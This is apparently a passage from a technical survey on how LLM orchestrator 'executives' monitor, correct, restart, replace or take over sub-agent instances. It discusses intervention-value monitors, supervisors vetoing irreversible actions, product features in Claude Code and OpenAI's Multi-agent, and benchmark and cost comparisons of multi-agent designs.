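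Harb and colleagues point out that η can serve as a safety margin for errors of this kind. A large margin prevents many needless interruptions, but it also lets more failing runs continue. A fixed η also doesn't account for timing. Interrupting an instance between two subtasks does little harm, while interrupting it halfway through moving records between databases could do a lot. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes learning a switching cost that depends on the current state and option.

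An LLM executive is likely to overestimate V in particular, because a replacement instance may lack what the old one had learned, which can make a fresh start look better than it is. The executive also faces many of its tasks only once, whereas a reinforcement-learning program can estimate both values over very many attempts.

### Learning to predict the effect of stepping in

Runtime monitors for LLM agents commonly produce a failure score and step in when it crosses a threshold. Vasudev and colleagues showed that interventions can do harm even when the predictions of failure are accurate. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) cite that work and train monitors to predict the result of the intervention rather than failure.

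Their theory concerns what a monitor must know. Let h be the trajectory so far, and Q_a(h) the expected utility of taking action a at that point, including costs. The advantage of intervening is

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

which is the intervention value. The monitor bases its decision on some summary g(h), such as a single failure score. The summary is *sufficient* if a rule that uses nothing else picks a best action with probability 1. When the only choice is between continuing and intervening, this means that one must be able to recover the sign of τ(h) from the summary, except in ties. A risk of 60% isn't sufficient in the example above, because the sign is positive for the locked file and negative for the damaged data.

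The loss from an insufficient summary is

Gap(g) = E[ maxₐ Q_a(h) ] − E[ maxₐ E[ Q_a(h) | g(h) ] ]

The first term is the value a fully informed controller achieves. The second is the best value any controller can achieve with the summary alone. In the example, the gap is 0.015 when the useless advice is harmless and 0.125 when it raises the risk to 80%.

A common way to improve a failure score is to calibrate it, so that about 60% of the runs with a score of 60% fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual methods stretch or squeeze the scale without changing the order of the runs, so any threshold on the new scale selects the same runs as some threshold on the old one. In one of their tests, recalibration cut the error of an agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the decisions.

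#### The household experiment

The main experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts through text commands such as "open" and "take". The agents ran on two small and now old models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers replayed each agent's run up to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original. They then tried three actions from that point, whereas an ordinary log records the result of only one. The actions were letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planner built into the environment, and quitting.

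Success earned 1 point, failure lost 1 point, and quitting scored 0. A handover deducted 0.05 points and each further step deducted 0.01. The monitors were random forests, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used 26 features of the run so far, such as the number of steps, the kind of action and the agent's stated confidence. The researchers changed only what the monitor learned to predict, and kept the features, the method and the form of the decision rule the same.

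The measure was *regret*, the difference between the best of the three results and the result of the action the monitor chose. A second set of runs tested points spread evenly over each task, mostly in the middle.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, mid-task set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
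| Advantage of intervening over continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Whether the intervention succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Utility of intervening | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utilities of both continuing and intervening | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Predicting the utility of intervening, rather than predicting failure, cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09 in the main set and by about two-thirds in the mid-task set. Where the failure score was above 0.7, intervening was the best action at 46% of the points and quitting was best at 48%. The expert could fail because an earlier action had made the task impossible or because too few of the 20 allowed steps were left.

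Predicting the advantage, which is the intervention value itself, worked less well than predicting the utility of intervening, probably because the monitor could also quit. The advantage is close to zero when continuing and intervening would both succeed and also when both would fail, but quitting is right only when both would fail. An executive can also abandon a subtask, so it needs estimates of the utility of continuing and the utility of intervening.

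#### A real handover

The expert planner is better than any helper an executive is likely to have. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 300 new household tasks, in which the monitor could hand the rest of a task to GPT-5.4 after any step.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |
| Hand over on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
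| Hand over on predicted results of each action | 35% | 45% |

The monitor that predicted the results of each action completed more tasks with fewer handovers. It also did better than handing over every task, presumably because the small agents finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 would fail. But its average utility was only 0.020, compared with −0.010 for quitting every task after one step. It also quit 28% of the tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better quitting and how much from better handovers.

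The benefit was smaller in other settings. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K and the research questions of HotpotQA, the intervention was only to have the same model answer again with a tool. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA drop could be due to chance.

When a further test replaced the second answer with the correct one, the benefit rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. Asking again was probably too weak an intervention on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the failure score may already have contained most of the information needed to decide whether to step in. These results matter for an executive that runs on the same model as its instances. In a small ALFWorld pilot with eight test points, prompting the same model to repair the run completed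 the task up to three times but beat leaving the agent alone at most once.

The large fall in regret also depends on the expert. When the expert took only two or three steps and then stopped, only the monitor that predicted both utilities still beat the one that predicted failure. The method requires an environment that can be replayed, which rules out real customers and most live websites, but a company could collect the data in a test copy of its systems. Trying both continuing and intervening took about twice as long as continuing alone, but in a separate experiment, running a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit.

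### One chance to replace an irreversible action

Canale and Soulis use LLMs as supervisors in their simulated online shop. The software pauses the agent before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task is complete. The supervisor sees the run so far and the pending action, which it can replace once per run. It can't advise the agent, and it has no access to the run's eventual outcome.

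To measure the effect, the software restores the shop to its state just before the pending action. The same agent then continues five times after the replacement action and five times after its own. The effect is the difference between the two success rates. Without this comparison, a supervisor would get credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. When the researchers restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

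The table separates runs that were heading for failure from those heading for success. The last column shows the effect of a single correction, chosen by a model that has read the full record of the failed run and knows that it failed.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Effect on failing runs | Succeeding runs in which it stepped in | Effect when choosing afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
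| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +47.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | +32.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +37.1 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | +45.2 points |

The five supervisors were about equally good at detecting failures and differed mainly in what they did and when. Supervision by Gemini 3.8 Flash helped 1.5 times as much as supervision by GPT-6.1 Sol, but even Gemini raised the success rate by less than 50 percentage points.

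DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with openly available weights, did significantly better as a supervisor than GPT-6.1 Sol. But it produced about 79,000 tokens of reasoning and answers per run, while GPT-6.1 Sol produced fewer than 9,000.

#### Diagnosis afterwards and oversight during the run

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at choosing a correction after the run and the weakest at choosing one during it. The gap between the two was 14.5 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 23. The other three models that did both showed no significant gap, so this may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

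In 81% of its live interventions, this supervisor made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to act early. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to change. An agent that has reread the refund policy can still miscalculate the refund 20 steps later, and by then the supervisor would have used its only intervention. An executive that can intervene again might do well to begin with this kind of mild correction.

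#### Failures that one action can repair

In this experiment, all the failing runs had about the same high risk of failure. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that agents repeated at least 80% of the time after a restart from the first irreversible action. The effect of a correction still varied enormously with the kind of failure. These figures average the corrections that 13 models chose afterwards:

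- When the agent had left out a refund and an email was missing or incomplete, one correction raised the success rate by 73.5 points (12 runs).
- When there were three or more kinds of error, it raised the rate by 13.4 points (13 runs).
- When the agent had made an unwanted cancellation and an unwanted refund, it raised the rate by 3.1 points (2 runs).

The last group is tiny, but the pattern makes sense. A single action can supply something the agent forgot, but it can't fix several independent mistakes or take back a refund.

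A correction can also make things worse. In the late-delivery run with the inadequate email, most models rewrote the email, which usually raised the agent's success from one continuation in five to all five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, from €2.66 to €12.26. The shop's checker had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so the change replaced a correct amount with a wrong one. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five when the software kept the original refund and let it write the email again.

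During live oversight, interventions on runs that were succeeding did almost no harm. Most replaced the agent's refund or email with another, and the agent still completed the task. The scoring nevertheless subtracted 5 points for each intervention. Subtracting 0, 10 or 20 points instead did not change the ranking of the supervisors.

False alarms would matter more in a normal workload, where a smaller share of runs would be heading for failure than the 71% in this test. If only 10% were, and GPT-6 Luna still stepped in on all of those and on 32% of the others, about three-quarters of its interventions would be in runs that didn't need one. Restricting the test to repeated failures also probably makes the interventions look more useful than they would be on ordinary failures, because instances recover from those by themselves more often. The results also come from small agents in a single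 simulated company.

### Lower thresholds for riskier actions

An executive can also give small reminders throughout a run instead of intervening once at a decisive moment. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when an agent retries a failed task. One part of the system works out what went wrong and writes guidance for the next attempt. Another part watches that attempt and steps in if the agent strays.

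They added the second part because agents soon stopped following the guidance. In 173 retries without live intervention, 71% of the agents were still following it at the fifth tool call, and fewer than half were by the 13th.

The system applies four checks:

- *Loop detection* looks for repeated calls to the same tool with identical arguments.
- *Intent drift* measures how far the current action departs in meaning from the task and the guidance.
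- *Expectation deviation* looks for corrections that the agent still has to make, and for destructive actions that the guidance doesn't call for.
- *Structural checks* remind the agent of unfinished corrections once it has made some progress or is about to submit its work.

To detect intent drift, the software converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and scores how different they are. The check is triggered at a score of 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for most other actions, and 0.55 for actions that only gather information. In high-risk cases, a second LLM has to confirm the drift before the system steps in.

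The value of intervening justifies this order. If stepping in causes a loss c and would certainly prevent a loss L, it is worthwhile once the chance that the action is wrong exceeds c/L. When c is 0.05, a search that would waste 0.1 if it were a mistake is worth stopping only if the chance of a mistake is above 50%, while a deletion that would lose 5 is worth stopping once that chance exceeds 1%. The drift score isn't a probability, so the formula can't supply the exact thresholds. The score also doesn't measure whether a reminder will help.

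AgentTether therefore has further rules against interfering too much. To step in, it needs both evidence from one of the checks and relevant guidance from the earlier failure. It spaces out its interventions and stops once the agent has made all the expected corrections. After the agent has made an expected change to the environment, AgentTether steps in only to break loops.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. An agent running on Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks at first, then had up to three more attempts at each one it had failed. Retrying alone fixed 53, retrying with guidance fixed 74, and adding live intervention fixed 85.

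The guidance also used evidence from the benchmark about how the run had failed, which an executive wouldn't normally have. But both the 74 and the 85 repairs had this advantage, so comparing them isolates the effect of stepping in.

| Field | Repaired only with live intervention | Repaired only without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 1 | 0 |
| Airline | 2 | 2 |
| Banking | 13 | 3 |

Only the banking result is statistically significant. Those tasks are long and involve many changes to accounts, so an agent has more time to forget the guidance and does more damage if it forgets. In the airline tasks, legitimate exploration can look like drift. Live intervention used about 4% more tokens across all tasks and took 16% longer.

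The benefit also depends on the agent. With GPT-5.4 on the banking tasks, live intervention raised the number of repairs only from 52 to 56 out of 86, because that agent already strayed less from the guidance.

The three banking tasks that live intervention spoiled averaged 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the 13 it rescued. In the logs, the same warning kept appearing around an action the agent had to take, and the agent may have kept changing its plan instead of going ahead. Some of the interventions could also be a result of the agent's trouble rather than its cause, since an agent in trouble sets off more checks. Either way, an executive that has given the same warning three times without effect should probably stop repeating it and consider that the warning may be wrong.

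## Changing, stopping or replacing a running instance

If warnings have no effect, the executive can try a stronger correction. The table lists eight, from lightest to heaviest. They differ in what happens to the instance's accumulated context and any unfinished work.

| Correction | The instance's context | Half-finished effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send information | Stays, with the message added | Stay, and the instance can carry on from them |
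| Revise the goal | Stays, including findings that served the old goal | Stay, though the new goal may not need them |
| Change tools or budget | Stays | Stay, and a new tool may help to finish them |
| Pause | Stays until the instance resumes | Stay, while the world around them changes |
| Stop | Survives only if the software saves it | Stay, with no agent working on them |
| Restart from a checkpoint | Goes back to an earlier state | Stay, unless the software also restores the environment |
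| Replace | The new instance gets only what the executive passes on | The new instance inherits them and may not know it |
| Take over the work | The executive has to read the trajectory to get it | The executive has to finish or undo them |

Changing, stopping or replacing an instance does not by itself undo what the instance has already done. Suppose an instance is moving 500 customer records from one database to another, and the executive stops it after 200. The software can save everything the instance has read, but the records are still split between the two databases. A replacement given the original instruction might report that 200 records are missing, so the executive has to tell it where the previous instance stopped.

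An engineer can make some of an instance's effects easy to discard. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic describes an option that gives an instance its own copy of the code repository. If the instance goes wrong, its unfinished edits stay out of the main copy. The separate copy doesn't help with effects outside the repository, such as an email that has already been sent.

Restarting an instance from a checkpoint can repeat an action it has already taken. If an instance issues a refund at step 45 and the software restores its context to step 40, the instance has no record of the refund and may issue it again. The usual protection is to give each refund an identifier that the payment system accepts only once.

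Checkpoints are still valuable for long jobs. Suppose each step has a chance p of a fault that forces a restart. To complete n steps in a row without a fault, an instance that always starts again from the beginning needs on average

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

steps. With a 2% chance per step, a job of 50 steps takes about 87 and a job of 200 takes about 2,800. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the 200-step job takes only about 224. These figures assume that the software notices each fault immediately. If the executive discovers a mistake that is 30 steps old, it needs a checkpoint from before the mistake.

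Anthropic came to the same conclusion with its Research system. Restarts were expensive and frustrated users, so its engineers built the system to resume from where the error occurred.

### Why the executive has to keep running

An executive that waits for its instances, as in the 2025 version of the Research system, can't correct any of them during the run. According to Anthropic, one slow search could also hold up the whole system. If four of five instances finish in three minutes and the fifth takes 20, the executive waits another 17 minutes, even if the first four have already answered the question.

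Most of the corrections in the table therefore require a *concurrent* executive, one that runs at the same time as its instances. It needs a Delegate call that doesn't block, an identifier for each instance, and another turn whenever something happens. An executive that waits can replace an instance or take over its work only after the instance returns.

Anthropic initially kept the design in which the executive waits for its instances to finish, because it simplified coordination. The company expected concurrency to make it harder to combine results, keep information consistent and contain errors. A correction can also arrive too late. An executive might read a log at step 12 and advise the instance to restore a file from backup, but by the time the advice arrives at step 15, the instance has already repaired the file. The executive can reduce this risk by making the advice conditional,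 as in "If you haven't repaired the file yet, restore it from backup."

Even the lightest correction can do harm if the executive uses it too often. Early agents in the Research system distracted one another with excessive updates.

### What current products allow

In Claude Code, instances started by the main conversation now run in the background by default. In an interactive session, the executive can't choose to wait for an instance unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI's Multi-agent, a beta feature for developers, lets the executive start an instance, queue a message for it, give it a further task, wait for updates, interrupt it, and list all the agents.

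| What the executive can do | Claude Code | OpenAI's Multi-agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a message during the run | Yes | Yes |
| Stop an instance but keep its context | Yes | Yes |
| Give a finished instance more work | Yes, except for the built-in Explore and Plan roles | Yes |
| Change one instance's tools | No | No, because all agents share one set |
| Follow the work | A report arrives at the end, and a file holds the transcript | A list gives each agent's status and last task message |

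The last row is the weakest. Both products give the executive better ways to redirect an instance than to find out whether it needs redirecting. An executive with a file-reading tool could presumably open a Claude Code transcript, but someone would have to tell it when to look.

Claude Code's instances treat a message from the agent that started them as ordinary direction, even when it changes the task halfway through. But Anthropic doesn't let such a message count as the user's approval or change an instance's permissions. If the user has stopped an instance, the software at first refuses any message the executive sends to revive it. It also blocks messages to a name that a new instance has taken from an old one, so that a correction doesn't reach the wrong instance.

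In OpenAI's feature, a message doesn't start a new turn, so an instance that has finished won't act on the message until the executive assigns it another task.

Anthropic also offers *agent teams*, groups of Claude Code sessions that one session starts and supervises. The messages between sessions include a request to shut down and a response to a proposed plan, which suggests that the lead session can approve a plan before work starts.

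Even in a concurrent system, waiting can cause a deadlock. Suppose an instance in OpenAI's feature needs data from the developer's own program. Over an ordinary web request, the program receives the instance's call only when the response ends. The response can't end while the executive is waiting for the instance, and the instance can't continue without the data. OpenAI's sample code avoids this by telling the executive to end its turn instead of waiting. A connection that stays open solves the problem more directly, because the program can send data while the agents are running.

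Some systems run instances concurrently but still wait for their results. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the coding agent Codex from the time of GPT-5.4, users can ask Codex to steer or stop a running instance. But when many are running, Codex waits for all the requested results before it answers. For large batches, each instance has a default limit of 30 minutes, so one that hangs can't hold up the batch forever. In Claude Code, an instance that starts others waits for their reports by default, so the middle level of a chain usually can't steer the level below it.

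### Revise and Stop in PORCHESTRA

PORCHESTRA's executive can correct an unfinished instance without running at the same time, because the instance hands over control. The executive has four actions:

{Delegate(Φ), Revise(Φ′), Stop(i), Finish(y)}

Here Φ′ is a changed specification and i identifies an instance. Feng and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The executive delegates a subtask, and the software creates an instance with an empty history.
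2. The instance works until it submits a result, asks for a revision, gives up or uses up its budget. The executive has no turn during this time.
3. The software adds the instance's message and the remaining budgets to the executive's state.
4. If the executive chooses Revise, the software changes the specification and records the change in the instance's history. The same instance then resumes with everything it has learned.
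5. If the executive chooses Stop, the instance ends, and the executive immediately gets another turn to decide what to do next.

The executive can use Stop only after an instance has returned control, so Stop can't halt an instance that is doing damage. An instance that runs out of budget pauses instead of closing, which lets the executive extend the budget without losing the work.

In the reservation task described earlier, the executive revised one instance three times. The original specification covered the calendar entry and the email to the client, and provided no tools for waiting, booking a cab or messaging a group. When someone else emailed, the instance asked whether the email mattered. The executive then added the rest of the task and the tools for it, on the condition that the client confirmed. An email from another person led to a second revision.

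When the client wrote, the instance believed the three minutes had passed and asked whether to read her message or stop. The executive told it to check the message and go ahead if she had confirmed. The instance still had the details of the calendar entry and email it had created, so it didn't need to search for them or risk creating duplicates.

A single revision can also change several parts of the specification. In the run about Greenland's population, the executive supplied a tool for running code, sample code for searching old versions of Wikipedia pages, and a budget of 15 steps. The tool alone might not have been enough, because the instance also needed instructions on where to send its query.

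Feng and colleagues tested which changes mattered by disabling one kind at a time on GAIA2's 128 tasks. The success rate fell by 10.2 percentage points when the executive couldn't revise the task, 7.8 when it couldn't revise the context, 7.1 for the tools and 6.3 for the budget. The largest and smallest drops differ by only about five tasks, so the order could easily be due to chance.

Revisions can mislead an instance too. In another run, an instance asked for help finding the website that had published a comparison of AI writing tools. The executive guessed the address academic-writing.org and told the instance to search there. The site belonged to a human essay-writing service, and the run timed out. An instance has little reason to doubt what its executive states as fact, so the executive should say when it is guessing.

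### Diviner's event loop

In Ghosh and colleagues' Diviner, the executive, called the Lead, works alongside several instances and doesn't need them to pause. A tool result, an update from an instance or a message from a human responder wakes it. It can then change its plan, propose a conclusion, or start, steer or cancel instances.

Suppose a service starts rejecting requests. The Lead has one instance examining recent software changes and another examining the systems that send the requests. A responder then reports that engineers have undone the latest change but the rejections continue. This message wakes the Lead while both instances are still working. The Lead can tell the first instance to look for earlier changes, or cancel it and start a new instance to investigate a different cause. It shouldn't rule out the latest change, because that change could be one of several causes.

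Cancelling an instance does little harm in this system. The instances are meant only to read, so they should leave no half-finished effects. The software also stores the evidence separately from the agents' own text, with its source and time range, so a useful observation can outlast the instance that made it. Instances that edit files or send emails don't have either advantage.

After each of the Lead's turns, the software saves the plan, the state of the instances, their instructions and the evidence. If a machine fails, another can continue from the last save without reconstructing the investigation from old messages.

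The design also corrects the Lead itself. When the Lead proposes a conclusion, a separate Review Agent compares the claims with the stored evidence and returns unsupported ones as questions to check further. The software limits the number of rounds so that the exchange can't continue indefinitely.

### Restarts in Erlang

Engineers at Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone exchanges, which had to keep working when parts of their software failed. Its standard library, OTP, includes *supervisors*, processes whose job is to start other processes and restart them if they fail. A programmer chooses one of three main strategies:

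- *One for one* restarts only the process that failed.
- *One for all* stops and restarts every process under the supervisor.
- *Rest for one* restarts the failed process and all those that started after it.

The choice of restart strategy depends on how the processes rely on one another, and the same is true for AI instances. Suppose instance A extracts data from reports, B cleans the data and C draws charts from it. If the executive replaces A because its data was wrong, B and C also need to start again because they used that data, so "rest for one" fits. If three instances are researching unrelated questions, "one for one" is enough.

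A supervisor also limits restarts within a period, by default to one in five seconds. If another failure would exceed the limit, the supervisor stops all its processes and then itself, which passes the problem to the supervisor above. This prevents endless restarts when restarting can't fix the fault. An AI executive could use the same rule and ask a person for help after, say, three replacements in an hour. For a single bounded task, a cap on total attempts is probably better, because slow failures could stay under an hourly limit all day.

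The comparison breaks down over what counts as failure. An Erlang supervisor reacts when a process exits, and it can distinguish a normal exit from an abnormal one. But an AI instance can finish normally, return a neat report and still be wrong. An Erlang supervisor would treat that as a success, so the inadequate email in the simulated online shop would never have triggered a restart.

Restarting is also less likely to fix an AI instance than an Erlang process. It works well in Erlang because the process returns to a known good state and many faults are temporary. If an AI instance fails because of an ambiguous instruction, a new instance given the same instruction is likely to fail in the same way, so the executive usually has to change something before it tries again.

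An Erlang process loses its working memory when it restarts, which is useful if that memory is corrupt. An AI instance's context can be both its most valuable product and the source of the problem. If a tool is down or a permission is missing, the executive should keep the context and fix the tool or permission. If the instance keeps returning to a false assumption, the executive should probably replace it with a new instance that receives only checked facts.

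Ordinary software can still handle crashes and timeouts as Erlang does, so the executive can focus on results that look fine but are wrong. Anthropic combines automatic retries and regular checkpoints with the model's judgment. Its engineers found that telling an agent that a tool was failing and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well.

### Taking over the work

An executive with its own tools may respond to a struggling instance by doing the job itself, which is sometimes sensible. Anthropic recommends keeping work in the main conversation if it needs frequent back-and-forth or is a quick, targeted change. In one of its sample programs, OpenAI instructs the executive to look up one of two proposals itself, even though an instance is already doing so, and to use the result to check the final comparison.

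When the executive takes over a larger job, it brings the clutter back into its context, supervises its other instances less, and will later judge its own work. The clearest case of an unwanted takeover is the serial collapse that the Kimi Team described, in which an executive in training goes back to working alone.

In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, every agent has the same tools, so only instructions can keep the executive out of the work. Claude Code allows a stricter limit, because a user can run the main conversation under a custom definition whose tool list includes the tool for starting instances but omits the shell and file-editing tools.

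If the executive does take over, it should stop the instance first, because they could undo each other's changes if both repair the same file. OpenAI warns in its newer Codex documentation that agents editing code at the same time can create conflicts, and recommends starting with parallel tasks that mostly involve reading.

### Learning from corrections

A revision is evidence about the specification that made it necessary. Feng and colleagues use this evidence to train PORCHESTRA's executive through On-Policy Orchestration Distillation (OPOD). A model judges whether the executive's decision was at fault and, if so, writes a hint about what the executive should have done.

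In the run with the 30 postal codes, the executive's delegation left out 18 crime rates that the instance needed. The hint was to include the rates already collected. Because the run succeeded after the revision, training on the final result alone would have reinforced the whole run, including the faulty delegation.

OPOD then compares two versions of the executive. The *student* sees the situation as it was when the executive delegated. The *teacher*, a frozen copy of the executive from before this stage of training, sees the same situation plus the hint. Training moves the student's choices closer to the teacher's by reducing

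ℓ_OPD = Σₜ 1{fault at t} · D_KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π⁺(·|sₜ, Hₜ) )

where sₜ is the situation at decision t, Hₜ is the hint, and π and π⁺ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for each possible output. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

For example, suppose the student includes the crime rates with a probability of 20%, and the teacher, with the hint, includes them with a probability of 90%. If we treat this as a simple choice between including and omitting them, the divergence is about 1.36. If training raises the student's probability to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and the executive has learned to include the rates without the hint.

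A second term, ℓ_RWR, reinforces decisions from successful runs, and the full training loss is ℓ_RWR + λℓ_OPD. The weight λ determines how much the hints count. Feng and colleagues tested the method using Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, as the executive.

| Training | Success on GAIA | Success on GAIA2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitation of expert records | 72.4% | 43.8% |
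| Imitation, then final results only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then hints only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then both (OPOD) | 77.9% | 49.2% |

After imitation training, OPOD raised the executive's score by about five and a half points on each benchmark. But training on final results alone produced more than half of that gain on GAIA and over 40% of it on GAIA2. Adding the hints raised the score by another 1.8 points on GAIA (about three of 165 questions) and 3.1 points on GAIA2 (four of 128 tasks).

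The benefit also depends on λ. The table uses λ = 1, the best setting Feng and colleagues tried on GAIA2. The worst setting that used hints reached 44.5%, less than the executive achieved without hints. Corrections therefore seem useful for training, but these experiments are too small to establish how much they add.

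## What hands-on and supervisory arrangements achieve and cost

An executive adds model calls, so a fair test compares the whole system with a single agent that runs on the same model and can use as much compute. Published comparisons often don't meet this standard, and their results depend heavily on which baseline they use.

### An early result and its token bill

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's Research system of June 2025. With Claude Opus 4 as the executive and Claude Sonnet 4 as the instances, it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. This is presumably a relative gain, in which case the single agent scored at most 52.6%, since the larger system could not score above 100%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The executive divided the work among its instances and found the answers,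 while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

In Anthropic's data, adding the second level also nearly quadrupled token use. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

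The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the design. A single agent might have done much better with four times the tokens, for instance if a simple program had run it on one part of the list of companies at a time. The comparison also included a second model, and Anthropic wrote the test itself. The 80% figure is a correlation from a different benchmark, so we can't use it to estimate how much the single agent would have gained from a larger budget. More tokens also don't simply substitute for a more capable model, since Anthropic found that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

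Some users would pay for the speed alone. Anthropic reports that running three to five instances at once, each making several tool calls in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. A single agent can also make parallel tool calls, so part of that saving doesn't require an executive.

### AOrchestra against single agents

Ruan and colleagues gave every system the same maximum number of steps. AOrchestra's executive could start ten instances of 50 steps each, and each rival could take 500 steps. The rivals included ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent for software repairs, and OpenHands, a general platform for agents. These are the results when every model call went to Gemini 3 Flash:

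| Benchmark | ReAct | Best rival | AOrchestra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA (165 questions) | 49.1% | 66.1% (OpenHands) | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (70 command-line tasks) | 28.6% | 34.3% (mini-SWE-agent) | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 software repairs) | 64.0% | 64.0% (ReAct) | 82.0% |

With equal step limits on GAIA, AOrchestra cost $0.79 per question and ReAct cost $0.07. The extra $0.72 raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, so each additional correct answer cost about $2.33.

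One could also spend the money on running the single agent several times. Ruan and colleagues report how many tasks each system solved at least once in three tries. With DeepSeek-V3.2, three ReAct tries solved 71.5% of the GAIA questions for about $0.08 per question, while one try of AOrchestra, with the same model running its instances, solved 67.9% for $0.14. With Gemini 3 Flash, three ReAct tries solved only 66.1% of the GAIA questions, compared with 80% for one AOrchestra try. On SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Flash, three ReAct tries and one AOrchestra try each solved 82%. A user benefits from the extra tries only if something can pick out the correct one, which is much easier for code with a good test suite than for a research question.

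AOrchestra's lead also depended on which model ran the instances. With DeepSeek-V3.2 running them, AOrchestra scored 76% on SWE-bench Verified, below mini-SWE-agent's 84%, although its executive still ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

The paper's cleanest comparison runs existing agents alone and then under an executive. On the 70 Terminal-Bench tasks, ReAct solved 20 alone and 34 as AOrchestra's instance. Mini-SWE-agent went from 24 to 31. Some of this gain probably comes from restarting with an empty context window after a failed attempt, which a simple restart program could also do.

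### When the task changes during the run

Feng and colleagues later reran AOrchestra and the single agents alongside their own system, PORCHESTRA, in which an instance can pause and ask for new terms. Gemini 3 Flash again filled both roles.

| System | GAIA | GAIA2 | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct (single agent) | 69.1% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Mini-SWE-agent (single agent) | 75.2% | 29.7% | 75.0% |
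| AOrchestra | 76.4% | 39.8% | 76.0% |
| PORCHESTRA | 78.2% | 53.9% | 77.0% |

With the same model, ReAct scored 20 points higher on GAIA than in the test by Ruan and colleagues. AOrchestra's lead over ReAct shrank from 31 points to 7, and AOrchestra beat mini-SWE-agent by only two questions. Setting up the single agent carefully can evidently matter more than adding an executive.

On GAIA2, where new messages arrive during the work, AOrchestra completed 51 of the 128 tasks, compared with 60 for ReAct and 69 for PORCHESTRA. Having to wait for an instance to return may explain why AOrchestra did worse than ReAct, since a single agent can react to a new message at its next step.

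But the pattern doesn't hold for every model. With DeepSeek-V3.2 running the instances, AOrchestra lost to ReAct on GAIA (60.0% to 63.6%) and beat it on GAIA2 (39.8% to 33.6%). AOrchestra still had Gemini 3 Flash as its executive in these runs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AOrchestra and ReAct scored within three points of each other on both benchmarks. PORCHESTRA beat ReAct more consistently, by 7 to 14 points on GAIA2 with all three models.

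It is less clear that the advantage comes from adapting to change. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PORCHESTRA completed 14 more GAIA2 tasks than ReAct. Eleven of these were in the execution and search categories, three were adaptability tasks, and none were in the category that tests timing. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving each instance a clean context and a short list of tools. The evidence that adaptation helps is stronger with DeepSeek-V3.2, with which PORCHESTRA completed 14 of the 32 adaptability tasks and ReAct completed seven. AutoAgents, which designs its team before work starts and then does not change it, completed no adaptability tasks with any of the three models.

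PORCHESTRA was also cheaper than the single agent, ReAct, in at least one setting, costing 36% less per task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GAIA2. With DeepSeek-V3.2 running the instances, it cost 40% less than AOrchestra on GAIA2 and 11% less on GAIA, including the cost of messages between the levels.

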